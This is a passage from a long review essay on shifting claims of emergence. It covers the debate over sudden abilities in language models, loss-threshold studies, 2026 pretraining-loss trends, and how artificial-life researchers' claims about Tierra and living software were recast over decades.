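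Li's own test used the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.16, and gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours give 1.5, although both average four hours. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as influenced by humans. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their first posters. Four led to accounts with signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

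These percentages are rough, because an agent could post irregularly for technical reasons, and one that posts regularly could be following detailed human instructions. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human direction in the posts, but these did not match the timing categories. The security hole and the false screenshots are stronger evidence against the original story, because they do not depend on interpreting the timing.

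Many agents interacted without direct prompting, but they did little that resembled a society. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. A separate study of the site, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), found that agents hardly adapted to one another and that none kept a lasting influence. It concluded that large numbers of agents and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialisation.

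### Old claims in the new papers

Several of the older claims have returned almost unchanged, while others have become conditional or limited in time:

| Older claim | Recent version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A program can be alive | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues: life begins when self-copiers take over | Little, but the test is easier than Ray's in 1991 |
| The same | *Self-Replicating Language Models*: alive under a Darwinian definition | More modest, because it names the definition |
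| Evolution in a computer could have its own Cambrian explosion | Kumar and colleagues: automated search may one day find worlds that have one | Little, and still a hope |
| A program's evolution is open-ended | Hughes and colleagues: open-ended for a given observer, perhaps for a limited time | More modest |
| The same, judged from short runs | *TerraLingua*: open-ended cultural evolution | Little, but about culture |

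Most of these researchers cite the earlier work. Kumar and colleagues begin with Langton's aim of studying life as it could be, but the attempts to measure open-endedness that they mention date from 2020 and 2024, long after the first activity statistics. Hughes and colleagues do cite Bedau's work from the 1990s, and consider most earlier accounts of novelty too imprecise or too narrow. *TerraLingua* says older systems stalled because their worlds had too little meaning for agents to build on, which is close to Taylor's explanation for Tierra.

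*Computational Life* cites Tierra and Avida, as well as earlier experiments in which self-copiers appeared without a designer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds that John Koza had found self-copying programs by random search, a result close to what the 2026 retest showed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". They also count Tierra among the signs that their own results "may be just the beginning" of the complexity to come, although Tierra always ended in stasis.

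## Sudden abilities in language models

In the experiments on conventions among language models, "emergent" described a pattern that formed in a group. Researchers also use the word for what a single model can do, and have argued about this use since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and summed it up as a change in quantity that produces a change in kind.

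A model's size here means either its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, or the amount of computing used to train it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models scored no better than guessing across a wide range of sizes, then scored well above that level at larger sizes. They concluded that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

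Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give these scores for adding three-digit numbers, which they take from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025):

| Parameters | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and there are no scores for sizes in between. The ability could have appeared abruptly somewhere in that gap or grown steadily across it.

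Another sudden improvement came on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing after seeing one example. Its developers suspected its design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing without that change. But size was only part of the explanation. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 tasks where two models more than twice as large did not, and Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

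People who argue about an emergent ability may disagree about whether the model has the ability, whether it appeared suddenly, or whether "emergent" is the right word for it. They often argue about all three at once, although the answers are largely independent.

### Whether the abilities exist

The best-known critics of the 2022 paper accept that the largest GPT-3 model was much better at arithmetic than the smaller ones, but they dispute how the improvement came about.

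In 2022, adding three-digit numbers was a leading example of an emergent ability. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by its agents. Language models' abilities have grown very fast, whether they arrived suddenly or gradually.

### How a metric can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model earns a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

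| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per token rises by 0.3, but accuracy on the whole answer rises by only 0.11. Between the last two, accuracy per token rises by 0.15 and accuracy on the whole answer by 0.49. A researcher who scores whole answers therefore sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump, even though the number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls steadily.

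Schaeffer and colleagues put this in general terms. They assumed that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss per token = (N ÷ c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

accuracy per token = e^(−loss)

accuracy on an answer of L tokens ≈ (accuracy per token)^L

They acknowledged that a model's errors are not really independent, so the last line is an approximation.

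Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then seem to lack the ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. If the answers are ten digits long, guessing each digit at random would give the right answer only about once in ten billion tries, so ten correct answers would show that the model had learned a good deal.

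Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

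Schaeffer and colleagues also went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found possible jumps under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases on a hand-compiled list. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The 92% depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Stronger evidence comes from tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with a metric that uses the probability a model gives each option.

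In another experiment, the researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. Networks that recognise handwritten digits improve smoothly with size, but they appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that many multiple-choice tasks show the same kind of jump, even though the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also produces a jump, since a small change in probabilities can switch a model's top choice from a wrong answer to the right one. This explains a jump on a single question, but over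 thousands of questions the switches should happen at different model sizes and average out to a gradual rise, unless most of the questions are about equally hard for the models.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier reports appeared to be mirages. Schaeffer was less guarded in an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

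### When only the whole answer counts

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One good reason for doubt is that many tasks require the whole answer to be correct. A payment goes to the wrong account if one digit of the account number is wrong. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

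For such tasks, whole-answer accuracy is a fair measure of the ability, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.60 changes what people can do with the model. The rise is real even though the arithmetic explains it. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

When answers are long, the change comes later and over a narrower range of accuracy per token. If answers are 100 tokens long, a model that is 95% accurate per token gets less than 1% of whole answers right. At 99% it gets 37% right, and at 99.9% it gets 90% right. A model can therefore improve steadily at predicting tokens for years but become useful for a long task within a small part of that time.

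### Thresholds in training loss

In a different reply, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) accept that researchers should use continuous metrics but report that some thresholds remain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plots test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

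The group, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had read. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2:

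- MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects;
- C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese;
- GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in English;
- a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then scored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA, is harder to interpret because a model can improve its score merely by becoming less overconfident. The score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better. A model that knows nothing scores 1.02 on average if it puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others, but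 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

In the experiment, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 a model gets by always giving the four options equal probabilities. A smooth Brier curve is therefore not enough to show that models were gradually learning to answer the questions. This somewhat weakens the LaMDA result, but not the arithmetic results, where small models were getting some digits right.

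Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They described the score, measured as the amount above guessing, like this:

score = f(loss) if the loss is below a threshold η, and 0 otherwise

Here f rises as the loss falls. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N:

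loss = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α, where α is positive

L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss threshold η then corresponds to a size threshold of N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α), which would explain why Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at particular sizes.

These results support a threshold but give little evidence of a sudden jump. After the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so the graph bends where the improvement begins. The 2.2 figure also depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues tested only one broad type of model, and said there was no guarantee that larger models would reach further thresholds.

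They compared their thresholds with "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt change, with several continuous measures, including word length and range of vocabulary, shifting together. A flaw in one metric would not easily explain that, but small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

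### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If the 2023 argument is right about a task, small models should make it possible to forecast how larger ones will do. Suppose the loss per token on a ten-token answer falls by a third every time a model doubles in size:

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1% |
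| 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 13% |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 40% |

A researcher with only the three smallest models could measure their loss, extend the trend and forecast 40% for a model eight times as large as the third. Someone who looked only at whole answers on a short test might conclude that none of the three could do the task. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and the researcher knowing in advance which task to measure.

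Researchers have tried several ways to make emergent abilities predictable. Du and colleagues mention a metric of "infinite resolution" proposed by Hu and colleagues, and a formula by Gadre and colleagues that relates loss to the error rate averaged over many tasks. The average is easier to forecast than the error rate on a single task, because gains that come early on one task and late on another partly even out.

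Tasks with a threshold in loss are harder to forecast because scores show no trend before the threshold, even with continuous metrics. A developer can forecast when a model will reach a loss of 2.2, but cannot know that 2.2 matters until some model reaches it. However, a small model with enough training can show where the threshold lies for a larger model trained on the same kind of text. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same threshold as one with 32 billion, because it had been trained on about three trillion tokens.

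Loss is a much poorer guide to a model's abilities after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for solving problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their general capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities therefore applies at the end of pretraining, where Du and colleagues tested it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, likewise writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

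### Faster-falling loss in 2026

In November 2026, loss itself seemed to show a sudden change. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), records the company's progress in pretraining and proposes that AI developers use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

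METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured using natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token was growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17% a year.

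The effect of either rate multiplies over a long text, as it did for the ten-token answers. The probability of reproducing a typical 100-token passage exactly would grow about ninefold in a year at the old rate and about six-million-fold at the new one. It would usually still be tiny, because there are many ways to write a correct program and a model doesn't have to reproduce a particular one. But the calculation shows why a small annual change in loss can matter a great deal for long tasks.

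The bend in the graph may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The commenter did not claim to know this was the cause, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If this is right, the loss was catching up with a trend that had been held back, and the rate since February may not last.

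Progress in what finished models can do changed speed at other times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time of the first "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at Epoch's general index one company at a time in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

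The acceleration has at least three dates, depending on the measure and the company, and one measure shows no acceleration. The success of the evolving program Geb similarly looked doubtful when judged by a median instead of a mean. A bend in one curve is good evidence that something changed, but finding out what changed requires other measures.

### What earns the word "emergent"

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this dispute has little to do with emergence. All three work at the Santa Fe Institute, which faced the charge of "fact-free science" in the 1990s. They want a stricter standard than surprise, and would call a model's success at a task emergent only if the model has formed new internal "coarse-grained" representations that account for it.

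A coarse-grained description replaces many details with a few quantities. An engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from the water's pressure and total mass, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. In a language model, the equivalent would be a few internal quantities that predict its answers without reference to billions of parameters. These quantities need not appear abruptly.

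Krakauer and colleagues add that emergence typically involves at least some of these conditions:

- Scaling: adding more parts leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system makes use of a compressed internal representation.
- Novel bases: it finds new building blocks with which to encode regularities.
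- Generalisation: what it gains from one task helps with others.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts produce complex behaviour with little help from outside. Quartz, for instance, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms fit together, though nobody designed or trained them to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in a great deal of structure from its surroundings, as language models do when they learn from vast amounts of human writing. The more information about the world that writing already contains, the weaker the case for saying that an ability emerged in the model. A sudden jump in ability is not enough to show emergence either, since nobody would use the word for a program that fails completely until someone adds the last loop and then works perfectly.

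One of the more promising cases that Krakauer and colleagues discuss did not involve making a network larger. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a compressed model that nobody built in. But another study described what the network had learned as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose its moves. Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider the case unproven. Their standard is demanding but reasonable, and researchers can test whether a network meets it by examining the network's internal workings, though for most abilities nobody has yet done so.

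Krakauer and colleagues set a further standard for emergent intelligence, which they think requires solving many kinds of problem with few resources by reusing a few compact ideas. In 2025 they thought language models had at best emergent capabilities, which might exceed human ones in the way a calculator's do. The comparison fits the Navier–Stokes result badly, because nobody had a solution to build into the agents the way people build methods into a calculator. But a search by about 10,000 agents uses a lot of resources, and they could fairly describe it as doing "more with more".

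The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the wider use of the word. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he counts an ability as emergent if it belongs to the whole network, no single artificial neuron has it, and nobody can derive it from a description of the neurons. For example, in a network that recognises cats, no neuron can do so alone. Havlík relies on Bedau's idea of weak emergence, in which one can find out what a system will do only by simulating it. For a language model, this means training it and seeing what it can do. Training can be extremely sensitive to the network's initial values. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing a single initial value by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing all of them with new random ones.

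This gives Havlík an answer to several objections. If people had built only large models, the abilities would have arisen in the same way, even with no small models for comparison. He therefore holds that a definition based on comparing sizes misses what matters, as does an argument about how steep a graph must be. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt), together with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík replies that a prompt is an input like any other, so the ability to use it belongs to the network.

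The defence is consistent with Bedau's definition, which never required surprise or speed. But it means that almost everything a trained network can do counts as emergent, including abilities that improve smoothly and predictably with size, and probably its characteristic mistakes. Calling an ability emergent then no longer implies that larger models will do something unexpected, and that implication was the reason for the interest in 2022.

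Krakauer and colleagues look for a simple description at the level of the whole, while Havlík stresses that nobody can work out the whole from the parts. A system can meet both standards, as a flock of birds arguably does. The table applies the criteria to three-digit addition in GPT-3.

| Source | Criterion for an emergent ability | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Yes, if a score of 8% counts as lacking it |
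| Schaeffer and colleagues, stating the claim they dispute | A model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably with size | Probably not, judging by their tests on similar sums |
| Du and colleagues | Models with higher loss lack it and those with lower loss have it | Untested, as they used word problems |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Success comes with new coarse-grained representations in the network | Unknown without a look inside the network |
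| Havlík | The whole network has it, and nobody can derive it from the neurons | Yes |

Researchers have not agreed on one of these meanings. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous". Their definition, however, does not specify what score counts as having an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still calls emergent abilities some of the most interesting phenomena in the growth of language models, then describes the argument that they are a mirage.

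## How the claims were dropped, and what the cases share

Artificial life's largest claims mostly faded without anyone formally withdrawing them. Thomas Ray reported in 2000 that Tierra always ended in stasis, but did not present this as a correction of the 1991 paper. Christopher Langton's doubts appeared in a paper about how to define the field. A field's size can change independently of how much its members claim, so the number of people and papers has to be considered separately from what they said.

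### The size of the field

The frequency of the phrase "artificial life" in books is a rough measure of interest. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (Aguilar, Santamaría Bonfil and colleagues, 2014) describes a search of Google's scanned books, which cover about 4% of all books ever written. The phrase becomes much more common from 1986, peaks in 1997 and then levels off. An even higher peak occurs around 1821, three years after Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*.

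The curve includes writing by critics, journalists and novelists as well as researchers, so it measures attention rather than research output. It is also a poor guide to whether a field can achieve its aims. By the same measure, "artificial intelligence" peaked around 1988 and was still below that level in 2014, but it would have been a serious mistake to conclude that AI could not succeed.

Researchers have kept up the field's institutions. *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) marks the thirtieth volume of the journal *Artificial Life*, which Langton founded as editor in the winter of 1993–94. The 2021 conference received 158 submissions and accepted 58 full papers and 50 extended abstracts. The Alife Newsletter had reached its eighteenth issue when it invited readers to the 2025 conference in Kyoto. The field is small compared with biology,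 whose leading journals have impact factors about ten times as high, but it did not collapse. These figures do not show whether funders lost interest.

Langton left the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1990s and has published no research on artificial life since. Langton's departure was a loss to the field, but it is weak evidence about the claims, because people leave research for many reasons and Langton published no retraction.

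Other researchers moved towards applications, according to *The death of artificial life*, a blog post from about 2002. It lists cellular automata that model epidemics and forest fires, evolutionary methods for finding good solutions to engineering problems, and plant-growth rules that became tools for computer graphics. Ray had gone to the University of Oklahoma to study genome data. The post describes the more ambitious ideas as having retreated "to the domain of philosophy". That is the opinion of one reader, who read Steven Levy's book ten years after it came out. Ray did continue to write about Tierra occasionally.

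An insider took a gloomier view in notes on a Monash University web page (2002), complaining that the field's interest groups had drifted apart and that almost all its main ideas dated from the 1950s. The writer bet that artificial life would dwindle within ten years, as cybernetics had. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was fashionable after the Second World War. The journal and the conferences outlasted the ten years, so this forecast was also too confident.

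### The fourteen open problems

In 2000 the field wrote down what it still had to do. Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, listed fourteen challenges that researchers had discussed at that year's conference. Their model was the list of problems that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900, which guided mathematicians for a century. Ray was among the authors, as were Norman Packard, Steen Rasmussen and Chris Adami. The problems fall into three groups:

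- Five are about how life arises from non-living things. They include making a simple organism from chemicals, and getting life to begin in an "artificial chemistry", a program in which simulated molecules collide and react.
- Five are about what living systems can and cannot do, including which results of open-ended evolution are inevitable.
- Four concern mind, machines, culture and ethics. The authors regarded these as more speculative.

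Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues called the problems "unabashedly long term" but thought that significant progress on the first ten was possible within a decade.

One of the problems came with a calculation. To simulate a single cell from its molecules upwards, over a whole life cycle, a computer would have to handle at least 1,000 times the volume and 10¹² times the length of time of the largest simulations then running:

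10³ × 10¹² = 10¹⁵ ≈ 2⁵⁰

Computing power would therefore have to double fifty times, which takes 75 years if it doubles every 18 months and a century if it doubles every two years. The paper concludes that a simple version should be achievable "this century", though better methods might speed this up and some chemical reactions might be harder to predict than it assumes. Like Farmer and Belin's hardware estimate, this forecast can be checked along the way.

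Most of the list is much harder to score. Aguilar and colleagues wrote in 2014 that researchers had made advances on all fourteen problems but all remained open. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life: sustainable self-replicating systems*, wrote that none had been solved. The two verdicts are not independent, because Carlos Gershenson is an author of both papers. Each verdict is also a single sentence that does not go through the problems in turn.

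None of the fourteen challenges has been solved, but that sounds worse than it is, because it is often unclear what a solution would be. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof solves one of Hilbert's problems, whereas Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues admitted that stating their own challenges precisely enough to measure progress was "often beyond our grasp". The last challenge, for example, is to establish ethical principles for artificial life, and it is hard to imagine what would count as having solved it.

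The first problem is to make a chemical system that feeds itself, copies itself, evolves and dies, a goal clear enough to judge whether it has been met. Gershenson and Čejková report that no laboratory had yet made an artificial cell that could even produce and maintain itself. Most papers with "artificial cell" in the title describe simple particles that share at least one property with living cells.

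Even careful negative statements can quickly go out of date. In October 2021, Gershenson and Čejková wrote that xenobots, tiny moving clumps of frog cells designed with the help of an evolutionary program, could not replicate. That same year, researchers showed that xenobots can sweep loose frog cells together into new xenobots, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* (2023).

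### From an achievement to an assumption

Ray wrote in 1991 that creating life was rather easy and that Tierra had done it. The 2000 list, which he co-signed, described the creation of living machines as still to come. He and his co-signers wrote that many people agreed it was "only a matter of time" before artificial life produced machines that were alive, intelligent, able to reproduce and able to set their own goals. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because such machines would have to do much more than Ray had claimed for Tierra. But the emphasis had moved from something already done to something expected at no stated date.

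Researchers had also become franker about evolution in software. The 2000 list records a common belief that digital life fell far short of its potential for innovation. Two years later, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* stated that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first "yet ultimately peter out". Some hope remained in 2004, when Rennard noted that programs kept acquiring more of the properties people associate with life, and expected the growing gap between these programs and the theory of life to eventually cause a "paradigm shift".

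In 2023 Scientific American reported that nobody had convincingly made artificial life. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, likewise finds "no credible examples" of life that people have made from non-living starting points. Stepney works in the field, and her review focuses on life inside computers. She reports that the argument over whether such life is possible "still rages", and assumes for the review that it is. *Origins of life* (2025), the introduction to the journal issue containing her review, adds that the answer depends at least partly on the definition of life.

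The claim began as a report of success, then became a forecast, and then a working assumption. Researchers became less confident in it without anyone having to refute it, but Ray was still insisting in 2021 that Tierra's creatures had been alive.

Some researchers have become much stricter about what counts as life, as Stepney's definition shows. A living being must produce and maintain itself, act towards its own goals, and adapt. A living system must keep adapting in an open-ended way. By her account, no program yet does all this, but some are arguably "partially alive". Most experiments study one mechanism, such as copying or growth, while the programmer supplies the rest by hand. Because each experiment has its own virtual world, researchers can rarely combine the mechanisms. *The death of artificial life* made much the same complaint more than twenty years earlier.

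Researchers could easily claim success for almost anything by calling it "partially alive", since many ordinary machines share some property with organisms. As a safeguard, Stepney suggests recording which requirements a program meets by itself, which its programmer supplied, and which are missing. For Tierra, such a record would show that the programs adapted by themselves, while Ray supplied the processor and the reaper.

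In explaining the problem about artificial chemistry on the 2000 list, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues also set a standard for the transition to life. Programs that start from random instructions, copy themselves and evolve would not be enough unless their internal organisation and the boundaries around them also arose from the activity of simpler parts. In the 2024 experiment with random bytes, the copying loops did arise from the interaction of short pieces of code, but the surrounding software imposed the boundaries by fixing every program at 64 bytes and cutting each joined pair in half. By the 2000 standard, the experiment did not achieve the transition to life, though the 2024 paper equated that transition with the takeover by self-copiers. Stepney cites the experiment more modestly, as one example of copying that emerges from scratch.

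### New hopes and new doubts

Some researchers shifted their hopes from software to chemistry. Gershenson and Čejková thought that if anyone ever built a system most people would call alive, it would probably be chemical. They suspected that software and robots had a built-in limit, because a formal system cannot change its own axioms and open-ended evolution may require such changes. They put this forward partly as a question, and the argument is not strong, because a program can rewrite its own code while it runs. Stepney regards such self-modification as a possible way past the limits of a fixed design.

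Stuart Kauffman, whom Scientific American describes as one of the founders of artificial life, now thinks the field cannot achieve open-ended evolution. As organisms evolve, old parts keep taking on new uses. The swim bladders of modern fish, for example, probably evolved from the lungs of their ancestors, and feathers that kept animals warm later helped them fly. Kauffman argues that nobody can list in advance all the possible uses of a thing, so scientists cannot deduce where evolution will go.

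The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. An experimenter can set up the conditions for something to evolve without predicting what it will be, just as nobody had to predict parasites before they appeared in Tierra. Bedau's weak emergence describes this situation. Kauffman's point does count against promises that evolution will produce a particular thing by a particular date.

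The philosopher Carol Cleland raises a different objection, to Langton's hope that artificial life would add to the single known example of life. She argues that chemical artificial life starts from parts of known organisms and so is not a new example, while programs and robots rest on a guess about which features of life are essential. In either case, biology still has only one example. This makes artificial organisms less useful to biology than Langton hoped, though it does not show that they are impossible.

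### How later writers described the early aims

The redefinition in hindsight that Brown and Michael describe also happened in artificial life, though usually in a mild form.

Langton at first defined artificial life as life made by people rather than by nature. In 1998 he redefined it as the study of natural life, counting humans and their products as part of nature, and wanted the phrase to mean nothing fundamentally different from "biology". Aguilar and colleagues took up this idea in a 2014 review. Many biologists now build computer models that would have counted as artificial life twenty years earlier, and the review suggests that the field may be absorbed into biology because of its successes.

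This is partly true, but biologists had their own reasons to use computers, and a biologist who models a cell does not claim that the model is alive. If artificial life disappears into biology in this way, its methods will have succeeded, but the strong claim will have been dropped.

In their opening paragraph, Dorin and Stepney accurately recall, in Langton's own words, that the first workshop aimed for a general theoretical biology able to make universal statements about life. They don't mention there that Langton also wrote, in the same proceedings, that artificial life would be "genuine life". An anniversary article can't repeat everything, but a newcomer who learned the history from such openings would get a more cautious picture of 1987 than the original papers give.

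A forecast can change as people repeat it. The Monash notes credit Langton with claiming that genuinely living machines would exist in fifty years, with 38 still to go, which puts the date at about 2040. Langton may have said so somewhere, but the claim looks much like Farmer and Belin's without its upper limit of a hundred years. Anyone who checks the shorter version in 2040 could declare a failure fifty years too soon. The 2025 history *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* avoids this by quoting the original passage at length. It remarks that the field still studies similar questions but is now "somewhat more modest in its future predictions".

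### Promises that became research tasks

Some of the early promises followed Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle closely. Ray's promise of a digital Cambrian explosion became two goals about cell types, which gave a small team several years of definite work. The hope for open-ended evolution led to a test in 1998, and researchers then wrote programs to pass it. The 2000 list turned the whole field's general ambition into fourteen tasks.

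The promise of open-ended evolution became less specific after 2006, whereas in the usual version of the cycle each round makes the promise more specific. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report general agreement, reached over four workshops, that researchers should define open-endedness by what a system visibly does and recognise several kinds of it. They found less agreement on which mechanisms produce it. Much remains to study, but open-ended evolution is no longer one task that a team could finish.

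Nobody could say what a program would have to do to count as alive, so no project could set out to create living software and report whether it had succeeded. Researchers therefore worked on copying, evolution or growth, and the promise of living software remained in introductions and interviews.

### Who was most certain

MacKenzie's account of the certainty trough implies that the people who produce a piece of knowledge should doubt it more than the committed users who rely on it. Artificial life fits this account badly, because the most confident statements came from people who had built the systems. John Conway had "no doubt" that a large enough Game of Life board would produce creatures that squabbled over territory and wrote PhD theses. Ray announced that creating life was easy after building a single system. The journalist Kevin Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that Langton had received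 a lot of press for launching a fashionable field. Langton did not find it absurd that artificial life might create its own civilisation.

One reason for the mismatch is that artificial life had few users in MacKenzie's sense. Nobody had to rely on Tierra the way an air force relies on a missile's guidance system, so the builders were also the main promoters. Brown and Michael's observation that scientists sound more certain when they need support fits artificial life better. Ray's 1995 call for volunteers was hopeful, and the technical reports that followed described negative results openly. MacKenzie's pattern holds for outsiders, since biologists such as John Maynard Smith were among the most doubtful.

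### The same pattern in promises about AI

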